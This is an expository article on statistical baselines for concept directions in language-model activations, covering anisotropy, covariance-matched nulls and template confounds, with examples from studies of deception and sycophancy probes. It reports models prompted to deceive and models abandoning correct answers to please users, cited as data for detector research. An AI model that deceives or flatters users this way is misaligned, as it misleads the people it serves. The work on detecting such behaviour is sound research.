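# Chance baselines and template controls for concept directions in language models

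## How a concept becomes a direction, and what the scores claim

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent. One common method treats a concept, such as truth, deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), as a direction in the space of those numbers. Researchers find a direction, compute a score for it, and present the score as evidence about the concept. The score means little without a comparison. A chance baseline gives the score that unrelated directions would get, and a template control tests whether the direction tracks the concept or only the wording of the prompts.

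### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then uses a lookup table to turn each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), the word "cat" becomes token number 1777, which is turned into a vector whose first entry is 0.41.

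The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update, partly from the vectors of other tokens, and adds it to the vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. In Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, an activation has 8,192 entries.

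A forty-layer model produces two thousand activations for a fifty-token text, one per token at each layer, so researchers have to choose which to use. The resulting direction is specific to the layer and token positions they choose. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the activation at the punctuation mark that ends a statement, at layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, averaged activations over the tokens of the model's answer, at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B.

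The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Braun distinguishes a weak form, in which some features correspond approximately to directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all do. He considers the strong form almost certainly false for transformers and the weak form well supported. The methods below need only the weak form, but the concept being studied must be one of the features that correspond to a direction, and the recipe will return a direction even if it isn't.

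### Two ways to get a direction

The recipe starts with two sets of texts, positives that have the concept and negatives that lack it. The researcher records one activation x for each text. The simplest direction is the difference of means,

d = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ is the average activation of the positives and μ₋ that of the negatives.

The other common route is to train a linear probe, a classifier that computes

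p(x) = σ(w · x + b).

Here w · x is the dot product (multiply matching entries, then add), and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p comes out near 1 for positives and near 0 for negatives. The weight vector w then serves as the direction. Logistic regression is the usual way to train it. A close relative, linear discriminant analysis, has an explicit formula,

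w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

in which Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class mean: it records how much each coordinate varies within a class, and which coordinates vary together. Marks and Tegmark proved that logistic regression arrives at the same direction given unlimited data and two classes with equal covariance.

The formulas differ only by the factor Σ⁻¹, but that factor can turn the direction a long way. Take a toy model whose activations have two entries, and eight texts:

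| Text | Activation | Score along difference of means | Score along probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 1 | (9, 6) | 9 | 3.28 |
| Positive 2 | (3, 0) | 3 | 2.34 |
| Positive 3 | (7, 2) | 7 | 4.22 |
| Positive 4 | (5, 4) | 5 | 1.41 |
| Negative 1 | (4, 6) | 4 | −0.62 |
| Negative 2 | (−2, 0) | −2 | −1.56 |
| Negative 3 | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.31 |
| Negative 4 | (0, 4) | 0 | −2.50 |

The positives average (6, 3) and the negatives (1, 3), so the difference of means is (5, 0), which points along the first coordinate. Within each class, the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together, and Σ has 5 on its diagonal and 4 off it. Applying Σ⁻¹ to (5, 0) gives a multiple of (5, −4). The second coordinate has the same average in both classes and doesn't indicate the concept by itself, but the probe gives it a large negative weight because subtracting it cancels variation in the first coordinate that would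 otherwise obscure the difference between the classes.

Which of the two counts as the concept's direction depends on its intended use. The probe's direction, (5, −4), separates the eight texts perfectly, while the difference of means, (5, 0), does not. Adding the difference of means to the average negative gives exactly the average positive, which adding a multiple of (5, −4) cannot do. Marks and Tegmark found a large practical difference between the two methods in LLaMA-2-13B. They took directions from true and false statements about cities, then added or subtracted them while the model judged Spanish–English translations. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated false statements as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse. The difference of means scored 0.77 and 0.90 for the two reversals and logistic regression scored 0.13 and 0.19,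 although both classified the statements about equally well. Most of the gap disappeared in the 70B model.

The two methods also differ in reproducibility. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeatedly split a set of topics in half, computed a direction from each half and measured how well the two directions agreed. For English text in one model, agreement at the last token was 0.86 for differences of means and 0.52 for probe weights. When activations were averaged over tokens, it was 0.72 and 0.18. The layer was not chosen for probe stability, so the ranking might change at other layers. Still, a low cosine between two probes may be due to noise alone.

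### What the scores measure, and what researchers infer from them

The cosine compares two directions u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine of two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In the toy model, the two directions have a cosine of 5/√41, or about 0.78, though they came from the same eight texts.

Researchers infer from a high cosine between the directions of two concepts that the model represents the concepts in a shared way. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) compared a direction for whether an argument is valid with one for whether a statement is true in the real world. They found cosines from 0.48 to 0.64 in two Qwen models and concluded that the models entangle the two concepts. Because all their prompts posed two-way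 questions in overlapping vocabulary, which could itself raise the cosine, they also compared validity with harmlessness and with a relation between word meanings. Those cosines fell between −0.17 and 0.13. Many papers offer no such comparison, so readers have to guess whether a cosine of 0.48 is high.

The projection score for a single text is the dot product of the text's activation with the direction, scaled to length 1. The last two columns of the table hold these scores. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) states the usual reading, that the further an input lies along the direction, the more it exhibits the concept. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses the projection this way to measure how strongly a personality trait is present while a model plays economic games, alongside another model's ratings of the trait and the moves made in the games.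 Those other measures matter because the projection measures the trait only if the direction represents it.

Researchers mostly summarise projections over a dataset with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. Guessing would give 0.5. The toy model has sixteen positive–negative pairs. The difference of means orders fifteen of them correctly and fails on one (positive 2 scores 3, negative 1 scores 4), for an AUROC of 0.94. The probe orders all sixteen correctly, for an AUROC of 1.

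An AUROC computed on the data used to find a direction shows only that the direction fits those data. Testing for transfer, which means trying the direction on other data, is more interesting. Good transfer is supposed to show that the direction captures something general. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on sycophancy about facts and tested them on sycophancy about opinions, and vice versa. The AUROC fell by only 0.06 to 0.07 in a Gemma model, which the paper takes to suggest very similar representations, but by 0.22 to 0.30 in a Llama model. Poor transfer is harder to interpret. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a deception probe reached 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61 on three other datasets, while probes trained directly on those datasets reached 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87. The activations therefore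 carried information that the transferred direction missed. Ying and colleagues warn that even strong transfer and similar probe directions do not rule out further directions, specific to one kind of data, alongside the general one.

Studies of transfer between deception and sycophancy have reached very different results. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports that probes trained on sycophancy transferred to false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Cosines between the two directions, measured at individual attention heads (components inside a layer), ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, and Pandey concludes that the models use the same machinery for both. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on true and false statements did little better than chance on sycophantic lying, at about 0.55. The two studies defined sycophancy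 differently. Pandey contrasted prompts in which the user states a wrong belief with prompts in which the user states a right one, which is already close to a contrast between false and true statements. Ying and colleagues contrasted cases where the model gave up its earlier answer to suit the user with cases where it kept that answer. A direction's label is a claim about the texts used to find it, which readers should check against the texts themselves.

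Steering is the remaining test, and the only one that interferes with the model. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs,

h′ = h + αv,

and watches whether the output changes. If adding a sycophancy direction makes the model more sycophantic, the inference is that the direction causes the behaviour and does not merely accompany it. The coefficient α has no common scale. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) scales v to length 1 and uses an α of 2,000 for a Gemma model but 200 for a Qwen model. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, mostly add the unscaled difference of means once. Their results also show how loose the causal link can be: steering helped on average over 36 behaviours, yet on about a third of test questions it pushed the model away from the intended answer.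 Detection and control can come apart as well. When Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model along a direction that identified falsehoods across all their domains, the model's preference for correct answers fell slightly.

### What the texts have in common

Researchers usually generate positive and negative examples from a template, which is a fixed wording and layout around the part that varies. For example, Marks and Tegmark fill in "The city of [city] is in [country]" to produce hundreds of true and false statements. The template also includes any instructions before a question, worked examples and the answer format.

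The template strongly affects the direction extracted for a concept. Braun and colleagues extracted directions for the same behaviours from the same questions with seven prompt types, which differed in whether an instruction came first, whether five worked examples followed and whether the answer was already filled in. Cosines between directions for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 across prompt types. Sampling noise cannot explain this range, because fresh samples of a few hundred examples under one prompt type gave directions with a cosine above 0.99.

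### An invented study

The following study is invented, and later sections return to it. A team extracts a direction for "deception" from one dataset and a direction for "sycophancy" from another, using a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. The two directions have a cosine of 0.45. A probe trained on the deception data scores an AUROC of 0.93 on the sycophancy data. The team concludes that the model represents flattering a user and deceiving one in much the same way, and that a single detector could catch both.

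To get deceptive answers for one dataset and sycophantic answers for the other, the team began the prompt with the same role-play instruction, which told the model to play a character and stay in the part. The negative examples in both datasets have no such instruction.

Real datasets come close to this. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on data whose positive examples had a system prompt calling for deception. In 29 to 41 per cent of those examples, the model gave the correct answer anyway. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on both these failed deceptions and the successful ones.

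The invented team's arithmetic is correct, and its conclusion may be true, but the scores don't establish it without answers to two questions. The first is what directions for unrelated concepts would have scored in the same model, which matters because activations spread very unevenly over the available directions. The second is what the positive texts in the two datasets shared besides the concepts the team named.

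## Why unrelated activations point the same way

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two vectors drawn independently and uniformly from all directions are almost perpendicular, but activations from unrelated texts usually aren't. Their cosine is often above 0.5 and, in some layers, close to 1. Researchers call this uneven spread of directions anisotropy. It comes partly from a mean that all activations share, partly from a few coordinates with very large values, and partly from variance concentrated along a few directions. These causes overlap, since a coordinate with a large average value also contributes to the shared mean, but they distort different scores.

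### A shared mean

Let m be the average activation at some layer, and write the activations of two unrelated texts as x = m + a and y = m + b. The deviations a and b average to zero and, because the texts are unrelated, are independent of each other. The dot product is

x · y = |m|² + m · a + m · b + a · b.

The last three terms average to zero, which leaves |m|². The average squared length of an activation is |m|² + tr S, where S is the covariance matrix and tr S, its trace, is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. As long as activations don't differ too much in length, the expected cosine is therefore

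E[cos(x, y)] ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + tr S).

Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, each with mean 3 and variance 1. The squared length of the mean, |m|², is then 36,864, and the total variance, tr S, is 4,096. The expected cosine between two unrelated activations, such as those from a recipe and a court ruling, is therefore about 0.9. The activations differ only in their deviations from the mean, and the expected cosine between two unrelated deviations is about 0.

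In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL separately over sets of fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. To see what each average represented, they ranked the words in the model's vocabulary by their dot product with it. All three rankings began with the same five words: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the average activation over general text from each average, the fantasy ranking began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports ranking had "victorious" and "triumph" near the top. The original averages also contained genre information, but the shared mean was so much larger that it determined the ranking.

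### Oversized coordinates

The shared mean need not involve all coordinates equally. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one term per coordinate,

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|),

and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The averaged terms add up to the average cosine, so dividing a term by the total gives that coordinate's share. Their four transformers have 768 coordinates per activation. If all coordinates contributed equally, each share would be about 0.13 per cent.

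| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of largest coordinate | Share of largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

In Word2Vec and GloVe, two older models that give each word one fixed vector, no coordinate contributed more than about a tenth. XLNet is the extreme case: in its last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the other 767 average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The large coordinate adds at least 32,400 to the average squared length of an activation, and the other 767 together add about 460.

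A large coordinate with a constant value would raise every cosine by a similar amount and barely change the order of the pairs. To test whether the large coordinates also affect which pairs look similar, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the coordinate with the largest share, recomputed the cosines of the same pairs and squared the correlation between the old and new values. In the input layer of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, the squared correlation was 0.999, so the deletion hardly mattered. It was 0.046 in layer 11 of BERT and 0.028 in the last layer of XLNet, so the similarities computed from the other 767 coordinates were only weakly correlated with the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, it was 0.819 after one deletion and 0.232 after three.

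These coordinates affect the cosine much more than the models' predictions. When the researchers set them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the predicted word probabilities barely changed. In BERT, the gap between the two effects was smaller. The coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, so a cosine that depends on them may reflect punctuation and position more than meaning.

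### Variance concentrated in a few directions

Subtracting m from every activation brings the average cosine of unrelated pairs close to 0, but it doesn't spread the activations evenly across directions. If nearly all the remaining variance lies along one line, most deviations from m point one way or the other along that line. Most pairs then have a cosine close to 1 or −1, and these values cancel in the average.

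The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, measure this concentration. Each is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions, the principal components. The effective dimension combines them in one number,

d_eff = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The effective dimension is 4,096 if all 4,096 eigenvalues are equal, and 100 if a hundred are equal and the rest are zero. The formula gives great weight to the largest eigenvalues, so when one direction holds half the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, the effective dimension is only 4.

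Timkey and van Schijndel found that between one and three coordinates still drove the differences between cosines in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet after they subtracted the mean. In most other layers, subtracting the mean was enough to bring the cosines much closer to human judgements of word similarity.

A more recent comparison shows that the size of the shared mean is a poor guide to the concentration. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) measured nineteen models that turn a sentence into a single vector. Some were ordinary language models, with the vector taken from their activations, and others were trained further to place similar sentences close together. The table lists six of them.

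| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Effective dimension as share of all dimensions | Variance in largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.3% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 0.2% | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 37.1% | 0.4% |

E5-large is more anisotropic than Qwen2.5-7B when measured by the similarity of random pairs, but far less anisotropic when measured by effective dimension. Its variance is spread over the equivalent of about 120 of its 1,024 dimensions, compared with fewer than ten of 3,584 for Qwen. The two measures differ because E5-large has a large shared mean and well-spread deviations from it, while Qwen has a smaller mean and deviations concentrated in a few directions.

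### How researchers measure anisotropy

The most common measure is the average cosine between random pairs. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) used it as a baseline. Two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are very similar if random words average 0, but less similar than the average random pair if random words average 0.99. The average cosine mostly measures the mean activation that all the pairs share, because it is nearly 0 whenever that mean is 0, even if a few directions hold most of the variance.

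Ethayarajh's other measure is the share of variance in randomly sampled words that the first principal component explains. The formula uses the raw activations without subtracting their mean, so the result reflects both the shared mean and how concentrated the deviations from it are. In the example with an expected cosine of 0.9, the shared mean alone would make this share at least 0.9, even though the deviations are spread perfectly evenly. Measuring concentration separately requires subtracting the mean first.

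An alternative measure needs no pairs, so it takes less computation. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) divides the length of the mean activation by the average length of the activations. If lengths don't vary much, the square of this ratio should equal |m|² / (|m|² + tr S), the expected cosine derived above. The paper reports both measures for three models, as ranges over all layers, so its figures can be used to check the formula.

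| Model | Length ratio | Length ratio squared | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.97–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.85–0.99 | 0.72–0.98 | 0.74–0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.85–0.94 | 0.84–0.95 |

The last two columns agree to within 0.02, so the size of the shared mean accounts for nearly all of the average cosine, at least in these models.

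### Measurements by model and layer

In GPT-2, Ethayarajh found an average cosine of roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, which then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo (an earlier non-transformer model) also tended to become more anisotropic towards the top, although BERT's last layer was less anisotropic than the one before it. In 2023, Jorgensen and colleagues repeated the measurement on the residual streams of GPT-2 and several newer models. All four sizes of GPT-2 had a non-zero average cosine in every layer. In the two largest, it started low, grew over the first few layers and rose again near the end. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX showed substantial anisotropy, and the Llama-2 models showed some, but much less.

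The 2026 figure for CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, never falls below 0.74, so the Llama-2 result does not show that anisotropy was fading as models improved. The results probably differ partly because Jorgensen and colleagues compared single tokens from ordinary web text, whereas Diera and colleagues compared whole programs, each represented by the average activation of its tokens. Averaging shrinks the deviations but leaves the mean unchanged. If |m|² is 1 and tr S is 9, two single tokens have an expected cosine of 0.1. Averaging over 50 independent tokens divides tr S by 50, which raises the expected cosine to 0.85. Tokens in the same text are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. Programs also resemble each other more than web pages do, and whatever they have in common becomes part of the mean.

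The choice of texts and tokens can matter as much as the choice of model. Parupudi measured 0.57 for Qwen2.5-7B using the last token of ordinary English sentences. For the coding model from the same family, the values range from 0.84 to 0.95 using computer programs and averaging over tokens. The layer matters too. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied questions that mix two languages, in models including several from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. They estimated the average cosine of random questions separately for each layer and warn that it can be close to 1 in the lower layers, where Ethayarajh had found the lowest values for GPT-2. A baseline taken from another layer, or from a published table for the same model, can be badly wrong.

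### Proposed causes

Gao et al. and Biś et al. proposed an early explanation based on rare tokens. Each training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of all the others. A rare token is nearly always among the others, so most steps push its vector in much the same direction. On this account, the pushes accumulate and the representations drift together, which gives them a shared mean.

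Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested whether rare tokens could fully explain anisotropy. They measured the average cosine in models that read text as characters or bytes. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a model that also predicts bytes has no long list of rare tokens. All of these models were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that used only characters or bytes for both input and prediction tended to be more anisotropic than the rest. The researchers also tested speech and vision models, which process no text. In three speech models, every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Most of the vision transformers were also anisotropic, but MiT was not, and ViT had low values throughout. Vision models built on convolutions instead of attention were mostly free of anisotropy, with ResNet-50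 as the exception.

These comparisons led the researchers to suspect self-attention, the operation through which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens. Attention computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and the dot products between queries and keys determine how much weight each token gets. In a transformer block with random, untrained weights, the outputs were slightly more anisotropic than the inputs. When the researchers added a common offset to the inputs and made it longer, attention became sharper, with more of the weight on fewer tokens. In versions of BERT saved during training, the average query and average key drifted in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones, and attention became sharper over the same period. The researchers propose that training favours sharp attention and that a shared offset is an easy way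 to get it.

The byte-level and speech results show that rare tokens cannot be the only cause of anisotropy. Attention does not make anisotropy unavoidable, despite what the paper's title suggests, because MiT and ViT both use attention and have little anisotropy. The evidence from training comes from one run of one model, and it shows that two changes happened together but not that either caused the other. A shared offset doesn't explain every case either. In HuBERT and one version of Whisper, both speech models, a layer's average cosine was not significantly correlated with the length of its mean activation. Rare tokens and attention may both contribute in language models.

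### Does it do any harm?

Anisotropy may not impair the model itself. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, an earlier version of the same work, wrote that nobody had shown it to be a problem for language modelling, but noted reports that removing it helps distinguish the senses of a word. Timkey and van Schijndel's results also suggest that it does little harm, since GPT-2 and XLNet predicted almost the same words after they deleted the coordinates that dominated the cosine.

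A high average cosine between unrelated texts also does little harm to many practical uses of the cosine. A search engine ranks documents by similarity, and adding a constant to every cosine doesn't change the order. Parupudi tested this on seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs, measuring how well the cosine and eighteen other similarity measures reproduced the order given by the labels. In ten of the nineteen models, no coordinate held more than 1 per cent of the variance, and there the best alternative improved the rank correlation with the labels by an average of 0.001. E5-large was one of the ten, despite its average cosine of 0.70 between random sentences.

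The other nine models had more concentrated variance, and cosine similarity performed worse in them. Its rank correlation with the labels averaged 0.324, and the best alternative scored 0.055 higher. Deleting the ten principal components with the most variance raised the cosine's correlation to 0.417, while deleting ten random directions had little effect. In the models with well-spread variance, deleting the top ten components made the cosine slightly worse, so those components carried useful information.

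Parupudi also tested which measure of anisotropy best predicted the gain from abandoning the cosine. The gain had a correlation of 0.95 with the largest coordinate's share of the variance, 0.69 with the average cosine of random pairs, and about 0.55 with the effective dimension. GPT-2 is extreme on every measure and exaggerates these differences, which narrow when the correlation uses ranks. Still, the result suggests that the effective dimension does not fully account for the risk. For steering, Jorgensen and colleagues found that a layer's anisotropy did not seem to predict how much subtracting the mean would help there.

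Most claims about concepts depend on the size of the cosine, so defending it as a way of ranking does not support them. For example, a researcher might conclude from a cosine of 0.48 that a model entangles two concepts, but the shared mean and concentrated variance can both change that number.

All the effects described above can distort cosines between raw activations. They can also distort cosines between averages over a single set of texts, as the story genres show. They affect projection scores less. The shared mean m adds the same amount, m · d, to every text's projection on a unit-length direction d. This leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. However, a positive projection no longer implies that the concept is present, and a threshold chosen at one layer may be useless at another.

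Taking a difference of means removes the shared mean m, because both class averages contain it and subtracting one from the other cancels it. In a linear probe, the constant b absorbs m. An average cosine of 0.9 between random activations therefore doesn't imply that directions for unrelated concepts will have a cosine near 0.9, and using 0.9 as the baseline for those directions would make real relations look like chance.

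Taking a difference of means cancels the activations' shared mean but not the effect of concentrated variance. Two sets of texts nearly always differ in ways unrelated to the concept, such as topic or length, and those differences tend to be largest along the directions in which activations vary most. Directions for unrelated concepts can then lean towards the same few components and have a large cosine, positive or negative. If the invented team's deception and sycophancy directions are both differences of means, their cosine of 0.45 could have come from an effective dimension of ten in a space of 4,096, but not from the model's shared mean.

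## What score two unrelated directions would get

A cosine of 0.2 between two concept directions can be strong evidence of a relation or no evidence at all, depending on the centre and spread of the cosines between unrelated directions. This null distribution depends on how the directions were produced, and it differs greatly across three simple cases.

### An even space

The isotropic null treats every direction in the space as equally likely. Take two random vectors u and v and rotate the axes so that u points along the first one. The cosine is then v₁/|v|. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so its mean is 0. The squared coordinates of v, each divided by |v|², add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same expected value, 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. One of them is the squared cosine, which gives

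standard deviation of cos(u, v) = 1/√d.

The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.036 in 768 dimensions, 0.016 in 4,096 and 0.011 in 8,192. In high dimensions its distribution is close to normal, so about 95 per cent of random pairs in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031. By this standard, almost any cosine reported in a published paper is significant.

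### A space as uneven as the activations

Activations vary more along some axes than others, and so do directions computed from them. If a researcher splits a few hundred texts into two sets at random and computes the difference between their mean activations, the result is noise, because no concept separates the sets. The covariance of this noise is the covariance of the activations, S, times a constant that depends only on the number of texts. The constant affects the direction's length but not its cosine with other directions. A covariance-matched null therefore consists of random directions drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance S.

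Measured along the principal components, the dot product of two such directions is a sum of terms uᵢvᵢ, each with mean 0 and variance λᵢ². The squared length of each direction averages Σλᵢ. Dividing one by the other gives

variance of cos(u, v) ≈ Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)² = 1/d_eff,

so the standard deviation is about 1/√d_eff. The effective dimension takes the place of d. The approximation requires that random directions don't differ much in length, which holds when the effective dimension is large. When it is close to 1, nearly every pair has a cosine near 1 or −1.

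Ying and colleagues put the effective dimension of their truth data below 100, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. If it were exactly 100, the cosines of random pairs would have a standard deviation of 0.1. A cosine of 0.2 would then be 2 standard deviations from zero, and about one random pair in 22 would be further from zero than that. Under the isotropic null, the same cosine is 18 standard deviations from zero. The invented team's cosine of 0.45, in 4,096 dimensions, is 29 standard deviations from zero under the isotropic null. But if the activations vary equally in ten directions and hardly at all in the rest, about one random pair in six would have a cosine at least that far from zero.

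Often one of the two directions is fixed, and the question is how high a cosine a random direction would have with it. If the fixed direction is a unit vector u, the same calculation gives the cosine a variance of about uᵀSu / tr S, the share of the total variance that lies along u. When that share is average, it equals 1/d, and the isotropic null is correct. The standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.32 if u holds a tenth of the variance, regardless of the dimension d.

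*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) computed covariance-matched nulls while studying how models represent refusal and moral judgement. In two of three models, the null was so wide that a cosine had to exceed about 0.9 to count as above chance.

| Model | Variance in largest coordinate | Effective dimension | 95th percentile of null cosines |
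|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 43 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 0.995 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, directions from two datasets on ethics and morality had a cosine of 0.90, which is below the 95th percentile for random directions even though it looks like a near-perfect match. A raw cosine is therefore almost uninformative at that layer of that model. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance raised the effective dimension to 39 at that layer in Qwen and to 89 in Llama.

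The null also depends on which token the directions are taken from. In Qwen2.5-7B, Reblitz-Richardson measured an effective dimension of 8.6 at the last token of the prompt template, just before the model answers, and 42.4 at the last token of the request. These give the cosine between two random directions a standard deviation of 0.34 and 0.15, respectively. The directions for refusing and for judging something immoral, both taken just before the answer, had a cosine of at most 0.32 in Qwen. A cosine of 0.32 would be 19 standard deviations from zero under the isotropic null, but the 95th percentile for random directions is 0.42.

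In OLMo-3 the corresponding cosine was no more than 0.10, against a null 95th percentile of 0.41. With OLMo's effective dimension of 14.7 at this token, about three random pairs in ten would have a cosine that close to zero. Because the null is so wide, small cosines are as uninformative as large ones, and they don't support Reblitz-Richardson's interpretation that the model actively separates the two concepts.

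A positive control tests whether a score can detect a relation at a given position by using a case where the relation is known to hold. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of each of several moral-content directions lay in the space spanned by the others. At OLMo's last prompt token, the scores were between 0.40 and 0.47, where 1 would mean the direction lay entirely in that space. These scores were below 0.557, the 95th percentile for random directions. Since even directions known to be related did not score above that threshold, a low score at that token would not be evidence that some other direction is unrelated.

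The covariance-matched null suits differences of means but not probe weights. When the weights are computed as w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), noise in the class means has covariance proportional to Σ, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes the covariance of the noise in w proportional to Σ⁻¹. Probe weights are therefore noisiest along the directions in which activations vary least. Training new probes on shuffled labels gives a suitable null for comparing probes.

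### A shared set of neutral texts

To save work, researchers often subtract the same neutral average from the averages of many concepts. This alone can produce a high cosine. Let a and b be the average activations for two concepts and c the neutral average, so that the directions are a − c and b − c. Suppose that neither concept affects the activations at all. The three averages then differ from the true mean only by independent noise, with expected squared lengths σ_a², σ_b² and σ_c². The noise in c appears in both directions, so their dot product has an expected value of σ_c², and

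E[cos(a − c, b − c)] ≈ σ_c² / √((σ_a² + σ_c²)(σ_b² + σ_c²)).

If the three sets are equally noisy, the expected cosine is 1/2. Noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of texts, so making the neutral set ten times as large lowers the expected cosine to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09.

The formula does not depend on d or the effective dimension. The effect moves the centre of the null distribution away from zero, so a researcher who compares the cosine with those of random directions, which are centred on zero, will miss it. With an effective dimension of 100, a cosine of 0.5 produced entirely by the shared average would be 5 standard deviations from zero.

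Real concepts shift the averages, so sharing a neutral average raises the cosine by less. If noise makes up a share q of each direction's squared length and the sets of texts are equally noisy, the shared average adds about q/2 to the cosine. Researchers can remove this increase by splitting the neutral texts and using a different half for each concept. Splitting doesn't help if the neutral texts differ systematically from all the others, for instance in layout, because that difference enters both directions however many texts there are.

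### A cutoff of −0.1

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured its null instead of deriving it. The researchers computed cosines between the updates that different layers add to the residual stream, for about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In five of seven model families, the updates of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, which means each layer partly reversed what the previous one had added. The cosines for single tokens formed two clusters, near −0.2 and +0.1. The researchers set a cutoff at −0.1, in the valley between the clusters, and counted every cosine below it as a correction.

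Their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 4,096 dimensions, so the isotropic null has a standard deviation of 0.0156. But the updates are not isotropic. In the layers where corrections were most frequent, the first 500 to 800 principal components accounted for 80 per cent of the variance. The researchers therefore also paired one layer's update for one token with the next layer's update for a different token, about two million times per layer. This preserves each layer's distribution of updates, including any shared mean, and removes only the link between the two layers' updates.

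| Null | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance of −0.1 from mean | Chance of a cosine below −0.1, if normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0 | 0.0156 | 6.4 standard deviations | about 1 in 13 billion |
| Mismatched tokens | −0.0038 | 0.0327 | 2.9 standard deviations | about 1 in 600 |

The measured standard deviation, 0.0327, is only twice the theoretical one, but the chance of a false alarm is about twenty million times higher. An isotropic space of about 940 dimensions would give the same standard deviation.

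The finding still holds here. Llama 3.1 8B has 31 pairs of adjacent layers, so at a chance rate of 1 in 600 per pair, a token would average about 0.05 corrections. In text the model wrote, the token "sustainability" averaged 7.6 corrections and the newline token averaged 12.4. A single cosine of −0.1 is weaker evidence than the isotropic figure implies, but a typical cosine of −0.2 is still 6 standard deviations from the measured mean.

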